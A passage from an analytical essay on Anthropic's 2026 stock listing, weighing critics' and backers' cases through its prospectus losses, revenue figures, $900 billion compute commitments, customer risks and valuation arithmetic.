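Matt Scherer, who had co-written a report on the dangers of an AI crash, opposed the listing whether or not it succeeded. Ten days before trading began, he argued that a successful sale might restore investors' confidence for a while without making Anthropic or its industry any sounder, and that it would "simply transfer risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people". Grace Blakeley, a British writer on economics, made a similar argument two days after the debut. She pointed out that each co-founder had sold about $280 million of shares at the offer price, and that the banks would earn their fees however the shares performed.

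The insiders sold little compared with what they kept. The seven co-founders sold $280 million of shares each, or $1.96 billion in total. That accounts for nearly all of the roughly 24 million shares that existing holders sold, so other early investors must have sold almost nothing in the offering. By Blakeley's figures, each co-founder still had a stake worth $23 billion at the end of the first day, so they had sold little more than 1% of their shares and would lose far more in a crash than they had taken out. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also bought another $26 billion of shares privately, so they were not trying to get out, although the chipmakers among them can expect some of the money back as orders.

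Scherer and Blakeley have a better case about what happens after the lock-ups end. Early investors paid much less than the public did. If Anthropic's value fell from $1.5 trillion to $965 billion, its value in May's funding round, people who bought at the offer price would lose about a third of their money, while those who bought in May would roughly break even. Early investors can therefore sell while the price is falling and still make a profit.

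Index funds could become some of the biggest buyers of the newly listed shares. An index fund copies a published list of shares, so when a company joins the list, the fund has to buy its shares, whatever the price. Many of these lists count only the shares that are free to trade, so the funds must buy more as insiders' shares come onto the market. Millions of people who save for retirement through index funds would own part of Anthropic without having decided to.

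Each saver would have only a modest amount in Anthropic. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that copies the whole US market would have about $120 in Anthropic if 6% of the company's shares were free to trade, and about $900 if 46% were. If Anthropic alone then fell 60%, the $900 holding would lose roughly $540. Savers have much more to lose from the other AI companies that their funds already own, and Anthropic's listing did not create that risk.

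People who choose to buy in a frenzy would be much more exposed, and Ruggie's plan depends on them. His clients can sell 20% to 40% of their AI holdings at high prices only if other people want to buy. If the crash comes as he predicts, those buyers will take the losses his clients avoided.

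## Critics who took Anthropic's prospectus as evidence of a bubble

Prospective investors could read Anthropic's accounts from 26 October. Several critics read them and concluded that the shares were priced far too high, relying mainly on a loss of $80.7 billion in six months and on promises to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The loss is poor evidence of overpricing. The promises are better evidence, but they mostly show that Anthropic would be in trouble if it stopped growing, which could be true even if its shares weren't overpriced.

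### Critics before and after the filing

Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that parts of the accounts had already reached the press through drafts and investor presentations. Two critics used this leaked material on 20 October, the day of Griffin's interview. Scherer (2026) argued in *Block the IPO* that the SEC should stop the listing because nobody could trust the financial information Anthropic released. McIntyre (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Will Be The Last AI IPO Of 2026, As Industry Collapses* that the company was unprofitable under standard accounting rules, whatever its managers said. He also cited Henry Blodget, the founder of Business Insider, who had pointed out that month-to-month growth flattened in September.

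The most detailed criticism of the filing itself came on 30 October from Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (2026), they accepted that revenue had grown impressively but thought the price still looked "bubbly". On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing to add its third-quarter results, and Scherer went through the footnotes the same day. Scherer (2026) argued in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* that the company's spending promises were effectively debts.

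Two well-known academics also gave warnings just before trading began, though neither relied much on the prospectus. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) quotes both. Gary Gensler, a former head of the SEC who teaches at MIT, told CNN "It's already a bubble", based on the money going into AI infrastructure and the history of new technologies. David Yoffie of Harvard Business School told *The Washington Post* that no company had ever grown so big so fast, and that expectations of further growth would be "off the charts". Yoffie was warning of disappointment, and did not call Anthropic a bubble in the remarks Landymore quotes. Gensler also made a claim about Anthropic that can be checked against its accounts. He told Bloomberg that "they don't have the cash flows yet", according to *Newsmax National Report and Bloomberg The Close* in his newsletter (Power and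 Consequences, 2026).

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $13 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026). That is one of the largest half-year losses any company has reported, but $72.4 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that can be converted into company shares.

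For example, an investor might lend a company $100 with the right to take ten shares instead of repayment. The shares are worth $10 each, so the investor is owed $100 either way. A year later the share price has risen to $30. The investor will now want the ten shares, which are worth $300, so the company raises the debt on its books from $100 to $300 and reports a $200 loss, although no cash has left the company. When the investor converts the debt, the company issues ten new shares and the debt disappears. If the share price had fallen back to $20 before then, the company would have reported a $100 gain, although its owners had become poorer.

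The existing owners lose the $200 because they have in effect sold shares worth $300 for $100. Later buyers bear none of this loss, as long as the valuation they use includes the ten new shares. Deducting the loss as well would count it twice. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's notes had in practice already been converted. The revaluation therefore gave no reason to think the shares were overpriced. It was so large only because investors had raised their estimate of Anthropic's value.

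That leaves about $8.3 billion to explain. Anthropic's operating loss, the amount it lost running the business, was $693 million. It also recorded another $8.8 billion of expense on its note purchase agreements. Parekh (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that this too was a change in estimated value. The three items add up to slightly more than the net loss, so Anthropic must also have had roughly $1 billion of other income, some of it probably interest on its cash.

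Less than 1% of the headline loss therefore came from operations. Revenue in the same six months rose to $16.3 billion from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and the operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion. Operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash, after using a net $1.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts. Nolan reports that this margin rose from minus 13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second.

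Scherer objected to the word "adjusted" when Anthropic told investors in October that it had made an adjusted profit. He had a point, since shares given to employees are a form of pay and reduce other shareholders' ownership. But even without the adjustment, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8% of revenue. McIntyre was right that the company was unprofitable under standard accounting, but the reason he gave, the cost of training models and building infrastructure, does not explain the second quarter, when Anthropic more than covered its training and computing costs.

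The main reason was that revenue grew much faster than computing costs. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, that had fallen to 48 cents, according to Parekh. *What Anthropic's IPO prospectus reveals* (Nusca, 2026) puts computing costs for that quarter at $5.6 billion and revenue at $11.6 billion.

Sam Ro, who writes a newsletter for investors, replied more generally on the day of the filing. His *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’* (2026) makes the familiar point that expected earnings matter more than past losses. This answers the objection about the $80.7 billion in losses, but not the criticisms based on growth and future spending.

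### How much the revenue figures can be trusted

Scherer's October article was mostly about run rates. A run rate is revenue over a recent period scaled up to a full year, so a company can pick a good month and multiply it by twelve. His example was from the end of 2025, when Anthropic announced a run rate of $9 billion although it had earned only about $5 billion in the previous three years combined.

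The filing confirmed the second number, showing revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It also showed that the $9 billion run rate had not overstated the revenue to come. Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than half of that $9 billion in three months. When a company is growing this fast, its run rate will be far above its past revenue and still too low as a forecast. A run rate based on an unusually good month can easily be too high once growth slows.

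His complaint about sales through cloud companies has held up better. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where businesses can buy Claude along with other software. On some of these sales, Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while OpenAI would report $80 of revenue. Both would make the same profit. If half of all sales worked this way, Anthropic's revenue would look about 11% larger than under OpenAI's method, which matters when comparing the two companies by revenue.

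In November Scherer added that the 2026 results were "less-than-reliable" because nobody had formally audited them. The figures are unaudited, but so are the quarterly accounts of American companies in general, because only annual accounts need an audit.

### The summer slowdown

When Anthropic left its third-quarter results out of its October filing, some people suspected that it was hiding bad news. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare full results to the required standard, and that the company had already given investors the main numbers. Those were revenue of $16.8 billion, growth of about 45% on the previous quarter and an adjusted margin of 11%.

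The final figures came a week later and were slightly better. Revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, and the adjusted margin was 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But revenue had grown by 144% in the second quarter, when the adjusted margin was 19%. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, of $567 million.

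Scherer thought the results suggested that growth had "slowed to a crawl" over the summer. He may have been nearly right, even though quarterly growth was 47%. That figure compares the total for three months with the total for the previous three, so it can be high even if nothing grew during the quarter itself.

If revenue had risen steadily by about 35% a month through the first half of the year, which would produce the 144% growth, June's revenue would have been about $5 billion. Even with no growth after June, third-quarter revenue would then have been $15.1 billion, 31% more than in the second quarter. So about two-thirds of the reported 47% increase could have come from growth before July.

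In September, the press reported that revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. Annualised revenue for the whole third quarter (the quarter's revenue multiplied by four) was $67.8 billion. Unless the July figure was overstated, revenue grew only a little in August and September, which also fits Blodget's observation.

Mowshowitz thought growth had probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. He blamed the slowdown on customers' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, data storage rules that put some of them off the newer Fable model, and competition from OpenAI's impressive Astra. Customers may also use less AI in summer. If he is right, the slowdown was temporary, but it also showed how quickly Anthropic can lose ground when a rival has the better model, which is a risk for a company with computing contracts that run for years.

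Prices were also falling. Cheaper new models and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Higher usage more than made up for this, but each price cut means that Anthropic must sell more computing to earn the same amount.

The operating loss had two main causes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and recorded $2 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the matching donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The computing cost is more revealing about the business, because Anthropic had too little long-term capacity for its existing customers and paid extra to get some quickly. The critics' other main complaint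 was that it had ordered too much for the years ahead.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

The October filing left the total for computing commitments blank, so everyone was adding up separate contracts, and estimates varied widely in the first week. Forlini (2026) put the figure in a headline, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion when chip leases were included. Bernstein and Cummings reached $795 billion.

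On 2 November, Anthropic filled in the total for its commitments, which was $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the total had risen to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Because the earlier totals were incomplete, the increase from about $800 billion does not mean that Anthropic signed $100 billion of new contracts in two weeks.

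Four suppliers account for almost half of the money. Parekh gives the figure for Broadcom, a chip company, from the October filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the other three figures from the November amendment.

| Supplier | Commitment | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | Five-year leases of systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips |
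| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Cloud computing |

Anthropic also has contracts with the chipmaker AMD, SpaceX's AI arm, SpaceXAI, and the smaller data centre companies Nscale and Lambda. It is building its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, which it expects will replace the expensive short-term capacity.

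Anthropic could probably get out of some of these commitments. Bernstein and Cummings describe $516 billion of their $795 billion total as broadly non-cancelable. Using the later filing, Scherer found at least $582 billion in commitments to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft that Anthropic cannot cancel. Each figure is about 65% of its respective total. Herrera and Kahn include SpaceXAI among the large cloud suppliers, but Scherer's list omits it, which suggests that Anthropic could leave that contract more easily. Scherer thought it unclear how much of the remaining $300 billion or so Anthropic would have to pay.

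He calls these promises debts, and they resemble debts in one important way, because Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies their minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. But a borrower has already received the money, while Anthropic, as Sean points out, pays only as its suppliers deliver. If a data centre opens two years late, the bill comes late as well. A long office lease is a closer comparison, because the tenant owes rent even if the office sits empty, but the landlord has to provide the office first. Anthropic could also regret its commitments if computing became much cheaper, as a tenant can regret a long lease if rents fall.

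### Thirteen years of revenue

At $800 billion, the commitments equalled about 12 years of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of roughly $67 billion. With the final figures, the ratio is just over 13 years. However, it compares payments that run until 2045 with revenue annualised from three months of 2026.

EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the payments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the larger figure includes the first year, the payments average about $106 billion a year until 2030 and then roughly $30 billion a year until 2045. So half of the total is due after 2030, and that half will matter little if Anthropic is still growing then.

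The near future is more worrying than the ratio suggests. Next year's computing bill of $106 billion is larger than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, even before employees and other costs. To cover that bill while spending 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $220 billion, a little over three times the third-quarter rate. The company acknowledges the problem in its list of risks: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

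Anthropic also had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including short-term investments and a credit line. (Scherer's figure of $96 billion probably counts only cash.) Mowshowitz points out that the company had spent very little of its investors' money. At the end of June it still had about $131 billion of the roughly $141 billion it had ever raised. The listing then brought in about $91 billion more before fees.

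If growth stopped for good, Anthropic could keep going for more than four years, until around the end of 2030, by a rough estimate. This assumes that revenue stays at $67.8 billion a year, the computing bill averages $106 billion and everything else costs $15 billion, roughly the adjusted rate in the second quarter. Anthropic would then be short by about $53 billion a year, with $238 billion available to cover the gap. The estimate ignores interest and counts the credit line as cash, although lenders might well withdraw credit from a company in that position. Still, it suggests that a stall would use up the shareholders' money first and would not bankrupt Anthropic quickly.

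The ratio also leaves out what the computing is for. Anthropic earns its revenue by running models on these chips, so more capacity lets it serve more customers. The third quarter showed how much a shortage can hurt the business, and a company that expected to triple its sales but ordered no extra chips would risk running short.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has signed contracts with its suppliers that run for years, but most of its customers have promised very little. Herrera and Kahn consider this mismatch the main danger in the filing. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which would cover less than two months of the following year's computing bill.

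Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign for several years and commit to a minimum amount. So far, customers who are free to leave have mostly bought more. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But that figure covers a year that included the extraordinary spring, and it is weak evidence of what the same customers will do in 2027.

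In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted profit was 15% of its revenue. If revenue had been 15% lower and costs the same, that profit would have been zero. A price war could reduce revenue that much even if Anthropic kept all its customers.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or some $8.3 billion, an average of almost $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them to OpenAI would noticeably reduce revenue, although Anthropic would still have about 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules on how Claude may be used. It should expect to lose that revenue, which came to around $2 billion over the nine months.

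Anthropic's reliance on Amazon, Google and Microsoft is harder to judge. They sell Anthropic its computing and sell Claude to their own customers, while also competing with it. Google and Microsoft also bought shares at the listing. Scherer sees circular dealing of this kind as a reason to distrust the whole industry's accounts. But the businesses that buy Claude through Amazon are mostly separate companies, so this revenue is not just Amazon's money coming back. Any of the three cloud companies could favour its own models in its marketplace or ask for a larger share of each Claude sale. However, together they stand to lose at least $276 billion if Anthropic can't pay them, which gives them a strong reason not to ruin it.

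### Which of the critics' conclusions survive

Bernstein and Cummings are the only critics who worked out what Anthropic would have to earn to justify its price. They assumed that investors want a return of 10% a year until 2031, and that by then the shares will sell for 21.3 times yearly profit, like those of other big technology companies. They also assumed that Anthropic will keep 23.7% of its revenue as profit after tax. If P is the price today, the revenue it needs in 2031 is:

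R = P × 1.1⁵ / (21.3 × 0.237)

Their answer is $519 billion, $80 billion more than Google's revenue now. The formula gives about $640 billion for the $2 trillion in their title, so they must have used a lower price or made an adjustment they did not describe. At $1.5 trillion, it gives about $480 billion, and Anthropic would have to grow by nearly 50% a year for five years to reach that. If Anthropic's profit margin were a third higher than they assume, $360 billion would be enough at that price.

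Very little of this comes from the prospectus. The starting price came from press reports, and the profit margin is a guess based on other companies. Bernstein and Cummings present the revenue target as a consequence of the computing commitments, but the commitments do not appear in the calculation. Their method is a reasonable way to assess whether the price was too high, though they call such analysis "highly speculative". They could have done it almost as easily before the filing.

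Their pessimistic case also shows that the commitments and the price are separate problems. If revenue reaches only $251 billion in 2031, they say, Anthropic will be worth half as much and investors will lose $1 trillion. That revenue is still more than twice what Anthropic owes in an average year up to 2030, so the company could honour every contract it had signed by November and its shareholders would still lose half their money.

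Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in six months, so Gensler's remark about cash flow is wrong if he meant that the company had none. If he meant that it had too little for its price, he was clearly right. At that six-month rate, someone who paid $100 for shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion had a claim on about 50 cents of cash a year, before Anthropic paid for any equipment. Tangermann's "nowhere near profitable" goes too far, because Anthropic had made an operating profit in the spring.

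Scherer's case is more mixed. The leaked $81 billion loss did not show that Anthropic was misleading people about its profits, but he was right to be suspicious of the profit it announced in October, because the third quarter turned out to be a loss under ordinary accounting rules. Anthropic can afford its contracts if revenue triples within a few years, so the most damaging thing any critic found in the accounts is his claim that revenue growth nearly stopped in the summer. That claim is probably close to the truth.

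The commitments are therefore a risk even for investors in Amazon, Google and Microsoft who never bought Anthropic's shares. These investors are counting on the $276 billion as future sales, and Anthropic can pay it in full only if it starts growing quickly again.

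## Investors who thought the price could be justified

People who defended Anthropic's price were betting that its growth would pick up again, and in October it apparently did. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of the month, up $10 billion since September. That 14% rise shows the business had not stopped growing, although one good month can make a run rate look better than it is. Whether this made the shares worth $1.5 trillion, let alone $2 trillion, depends on how long such growth lasts and how much of the revenue Anthropic keeps as profit.

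### What the backers expected

Six of Anthropic's backers told the *Financial Times* in August that they expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*. Turner adds that annualised revenue was expected to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of 2026. If it grew in November and December as it did in October, it would just reach $100 billion.

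The highest forecast, $2.4 trillion, came from one early investor, who did not want to be named. Tully (2026) reports in *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX* that the investor expected the shares to be priced at a valuation of about $1.8 trillion and then trade at $2.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion. He thought the company was really worth the higher figure. He argued that businesses saw Anthropic as the leading maker of general-purpose models, and that although free open models would push prices down, usage would "continue to explode", so Anthropic could slow down and still be enormously valuable.

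He gave no figure for future profits, and he owned shares that would gain from a high price. He also predicted that people would keep saying "I feel like I have to own it". Ruggie expected this fear of missing out to create a bubble. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reported that Anthropic eventually sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

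Bankers and investors argued that Anthropic was cheap compared with other fast-growing companies. A valuation of $1.5 trillion was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and $2 trillion was about 30 times. In August the software company Palantir was trading at 53 times its expected revenue for the year, and SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare at almost 42 times, according to Wang in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. Anthropic was also growing much faster than Palantir.

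The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz had noticed the same gap in the spring. In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, he attributed it partly to Anthropic's need for capital and to doubts about its eventual profits. Those doubts are reasonable given that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was only 1.72 times its spending on computing, according to the research firm Sacra. A typical software company spends a far smaller share of its revenue on serving customers. The comparison also doesn't refute Griffin, because Anthropic can be cheaper than Palantir and still be overpriced if AI shares in general cost too much.

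### What a buyer needs to happen

Bernstein and Cummings's method of working out the revenue that a price requires also works with other assumptions. Suppose that the investor again wants 10% a year for five years, but that the shares will then sell for 25 times yearly profit. With P for today's price and m for the share of revenue that Anthropic keeps as profit after tax, the formula becomes:

R = P × 1.1⁵ / (25 × m)

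At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company must be worth about $2.4 trillion in five years, which requires a yearly profit of $97 billion. The table shows the revenue needed to earn that profit at two profit margins, and how fast revenue must grow each year to reach that level from $67.8 billion, the annualised figure for the third quarter.

| Price today | Net margin | Revenue needed | Growth per year |
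|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 30% | $322 billion | 37% |
| $1.5 trillion | 15% | $644 billion | 57% |
| $2 trillion | 30% | $429 billion | 45% |
| $2 trillion | 15% | $859 billion | 66% |

The growth an investor needs depends more on the margin than on the price. An investor needs less growth at a price of $2 trillion and a 30% margin than at $1.5 trillion and a 15% margin. A 30% margin is a generous assumption for Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter. However, starting from October's run rate of $81 billion lowers the first figure in the last column from 37% to 32%.

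The calculation leaves out dilution from the new shares that Anthropic will issue in future, which will give each existing share a smaller part of the profit. If the number of shares grew by 2% a year, the company would need $356 billion of revenue instead of $322 billion. The $1.5 trillion already includes shares promised to staff. Dina reports that at $78 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.4 trillion with stock options and restricted shares and closer to $1 trillion without them. The larger figure is the right one for a buyer, since most of the promised shares will probably be issued.

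Very few companies of this size have grown by 37% a year for five years. Apple's sales rose from $65 billion in financial year 2010 to $234 billion in 2015, or about 29% a year, during the best years of the iPhone. Amazon's sales were $61 billion in 2012 and grew by about 24% a year over the next five years. If Anthropic matched Apple's pace and kept 30% of its revenue as profit, someone who bought at $1.5 trillion would earn about 4% a year, and someone who bought at $2 trillion would lose money.

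Nvidia is the exception. Its yearly revenue went from $61 billion to more than $210 billion in two years, so growth on the scale Anthropic needed is possible. But Nvidia had few serious competitors and very high margins during that time, while Anthropic had a strong rival in OpenAI and was cutting its prices.

Anthropic's own forecast is well above the path in the table. Wang's sources said that the company projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. If it reaches that, it will need to grow by only about 17% a year until 2031 to justify a price of $1.5 trillion, or 29% a year to justify $2 trillion. ION Analytics makes the price look cheap by noting that $2 trillion is just ten times the revenue forecast for 2028. But the price already reflects much of that growth. With $195 billion of revenue, a 30% margin and a price of 25 times profit, Anthropic would be worth about $1.46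 trillion in 2028, slightly less than its November 2026 price. For the shares to be worth more by then, investors would have to expect several more years of fast growth and pay a higher multiple of profit.

Nizar Tarhuni of the data company PitchBook gave a different reason for confidence at a conference on 7 December. He said investors in most AI companies have to rely on profits more than ten years away, but Anthropic is growing so fast that they can feel "more comfortable underwriting the cash flows in year two" and year three (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Wall Street still can’t price AI*). However, near-term profits can justify only a small part of the price. Even if Anthropic kept 30% of its revenue as profit from the start and grew by 37% a year, its first five years of profit would be worth only about $200 billion today, or 14% of $1.5 trillion.

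### Estimates by people outside the company

The best independent support for $1.5 trillion came from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University well known for his public valuations of companies. Two days after the filing, he valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion. He expected revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036, with 27.5% of it left as operating profit, and used a cost of capital (the yearly return investors require) of 9.74%, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). Revenue would have to grow about 31% a year for ten years to reach that level.

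In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) was not especially impressed by the company's current finances. He described an operating loss of over $8 billion for the first half of the year, but the actual operating loss was $693 million. The mistake hardly affects his result, which depends on how the company does in the 2030s. He compared reading the prospectus to looking at a gifted kindergartner's report card and deciding how much to save for college.

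His estimate supports the price of the November sale but not $2 trillion. Someone who bought shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation will earn a little under 10% a year if his forecast is exactly right, and less if Anthropic falls short of it. In his worst case, revenue in 2036 is only $200 billion, and the shares would have been far too expensive.

PitchBook's analyst Harrison Rolfes was stricter. In June, he calculated in *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026) that, with a required return of 12%, even the $965 billion valuation from the last private funding round needed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. In his most optimistic case, the company was worth between $1.15 trillion and $1.65 trillion, a range that included the listing price but not $2 trillion.

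That optimistic case needed a gross margin of at least 55%. Rolfes estimated the margin by subtracting computing costs from revenue, and expected about 44% in the second quarter. His method gives 52% for that quarter using the final figures, but 42% for the third quarter, which he had called the real test. The margin should recover if Anthropic replaces its expensive short-term computing capacity as planned.

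Estimates of the revenue needed to justify a $2 trillion valuation vary even more. Chan Ahn, whom Webull cites, thought Anthropic would need about $725 billion by 2036 for investors to earn 10% a year, or $950 billion for them to earn 13%. The research firm New Constructs put the requirement at $3.6 trillion by 2035, according to *Anthropic’s $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (Mawson, 2026).

Most of the difference between Ahn and New Constructs probably comes from the margin. Ahn assumed that a quarter of revenue would become free cash. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* that New Constructs thought Anthropic would need profits twice Nvidia's. On $3.6 trillion of revenue, that is a margin of roughly a tenth. New Constructs was working from 2025 results and leaked details. By the time of the filing, a margin that low was a pessimistic guess, because Anthropic had made an operating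 profit of 8% of revenue in the spring while still growing very quickly.

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance scholar, thought it was hopeless to estimate the value of a company this young. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he objected that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics. The spread of these estimates supports his objection. But investors still have to decide whether to buy, and they can at least use the arithmetic to see which beliefs their decision depends on.

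Some forecasts for Anthropic have also been too low. In January the investment firm Coatue expected revenue of $18 billion for the whole of 2026, according to Newcomer (2026), in *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months. But even if Anthropic reached Coatue's projected valuation for 2030, an investor who bought shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation in November 2026 would earn only about 7% a year over four years.

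### A market the size of the American economy

Anthropic told investors that its market could be worth $30 trillion a year, roughly the economic output of the United States. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) explains that such a figure is the revenue a company would have if it made every possible sale, not a forecast. Companies often present one before a listing to justify a price far above their current revenue.

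Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) argues that analysts should compare spending on Claude with the wages of the people who now do the work, such as checking a company's books before a merger, rather than with the $1 trillion that the world spends on software. If Anthropic can win some of the money that companies now spend on wages as well as software, $322 billion of revenue in five years looks much less extravagant.

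However, the size of the market is a poor guide to how much Anthropic could earn from it. If a task costs a company $100 in wages and two competing AI suppliers can do it for $5, the company will keep most of the saving. If prices fall, a $30 trillion market could produce only modest revenue for all its suppliers.

Buyers at $1.5 trillion needed Anthropic to become roughly as big and profitable as Google within about five years. That was a great deal to ask, but the $322 billion of revenue in the first row of the table is less than Google takes in now. The technology columnist John Gruber (2026) overstated what the price required when he concluded, in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, that the listing made sense only if Anthropic was about to build a godlike superintelligence. He was writing after Reuters reported that a draft of the prospectus ranked AI above industrialisation,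 electricity and the internet.

Anthropic plans to stay ahead by "closing the loop", its term for using its models to help build their successors. Mowshowitz considers this the core of the business plan in the prospectus. If Claude can write the code and run the experiments for the next model, better models should arrive sooner, and the company may find cheaper ways to run them. Either would improve the margin, the first because customers pay more for the best model and the second because each answer would cost less to produce. Rolfes notes that Claude was already involved in more than 80% of the code that Anthropic put into use.

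The plan has a weakness for shareholders, since OpenAI and Google can do the same with their own models. If all three improve at the same speed, their customers get better AI but none of them gains an advantage. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop. Anthropic may therefore need some of this work just to keep its current customers, which is a weaker reason to pay $1.5 trillion than a lasting lead would be.

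### Suppliers who bought shares

Seven buyers agreed in advance to the $26 billion private sale alongside the listing: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures chips for much of the industry. Bankers call such buyers cornerstone investors, because their commitment encourages others to buy. The purchases depended on the listing going through, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

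These companies know Anthropic's business unusually well. Google can see how much computing Anthropic uses, and Nvidia knows how many chips it orders. But *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic. A supplier can profit from buying overpriced shares. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares worth $7 billion. If the investment brings it $10 billion in extra orders and half of that is profit, the chipmaker comes out $2 billion ahead. A pension fund that paid the same price would have lost $3 billion.

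Almost half of the money also came from earlier commitments rather than new confidence in Anthropic. Google had already offered the company up to $20 billion in financing, and its $10 billion purchase reduced that offer by the same amount. AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of shares. Anthropic benefited from getting this $12.5 billion sooner and without the original conditions, but the two suppliers had agreed to most of the risk before anyone knew the listing price. Their purchases suggest that they expect Anthropic to survive and keep ordering, which is a much weaker claim than saying its shares are worth $1.5 trillion.

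Critics use the term "circular financing" for deals in which a supplier invests in an AI company, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Both can then report growth although no outside customer has paid for anything. Anthropic has made such deals. Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*.

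Defenders of the price reply that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses other than partners such as Amazon and Google. Mawson reports that no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest customers' share fell from about 36% in the first quarter to about 21% in the third. Rolfes suspected in June that Amazon and Google accounted for 15% to 30% of revenue, but he did not think accounting between partners could explain more than 1,000 companies each spending over $1 million a year. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, so customers were covering its day-to-day costs without help from investors.

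This is a good answer to the charge that the revenue is fake, but it is less reassuring about the suppliers, who are still counting on money that Anthropic has yet to earn. Some of Anthropic's customers are probably start-ups that also pay with investors' money and would cut back if they could no longer raise it. But the suppliers could not fund Anthropic's computing purchases by themselves for long, because their $26 billion would cover about three months at the average rate Anthropic has agreed to buy until 2030.

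## Whether there will be too many AI chips

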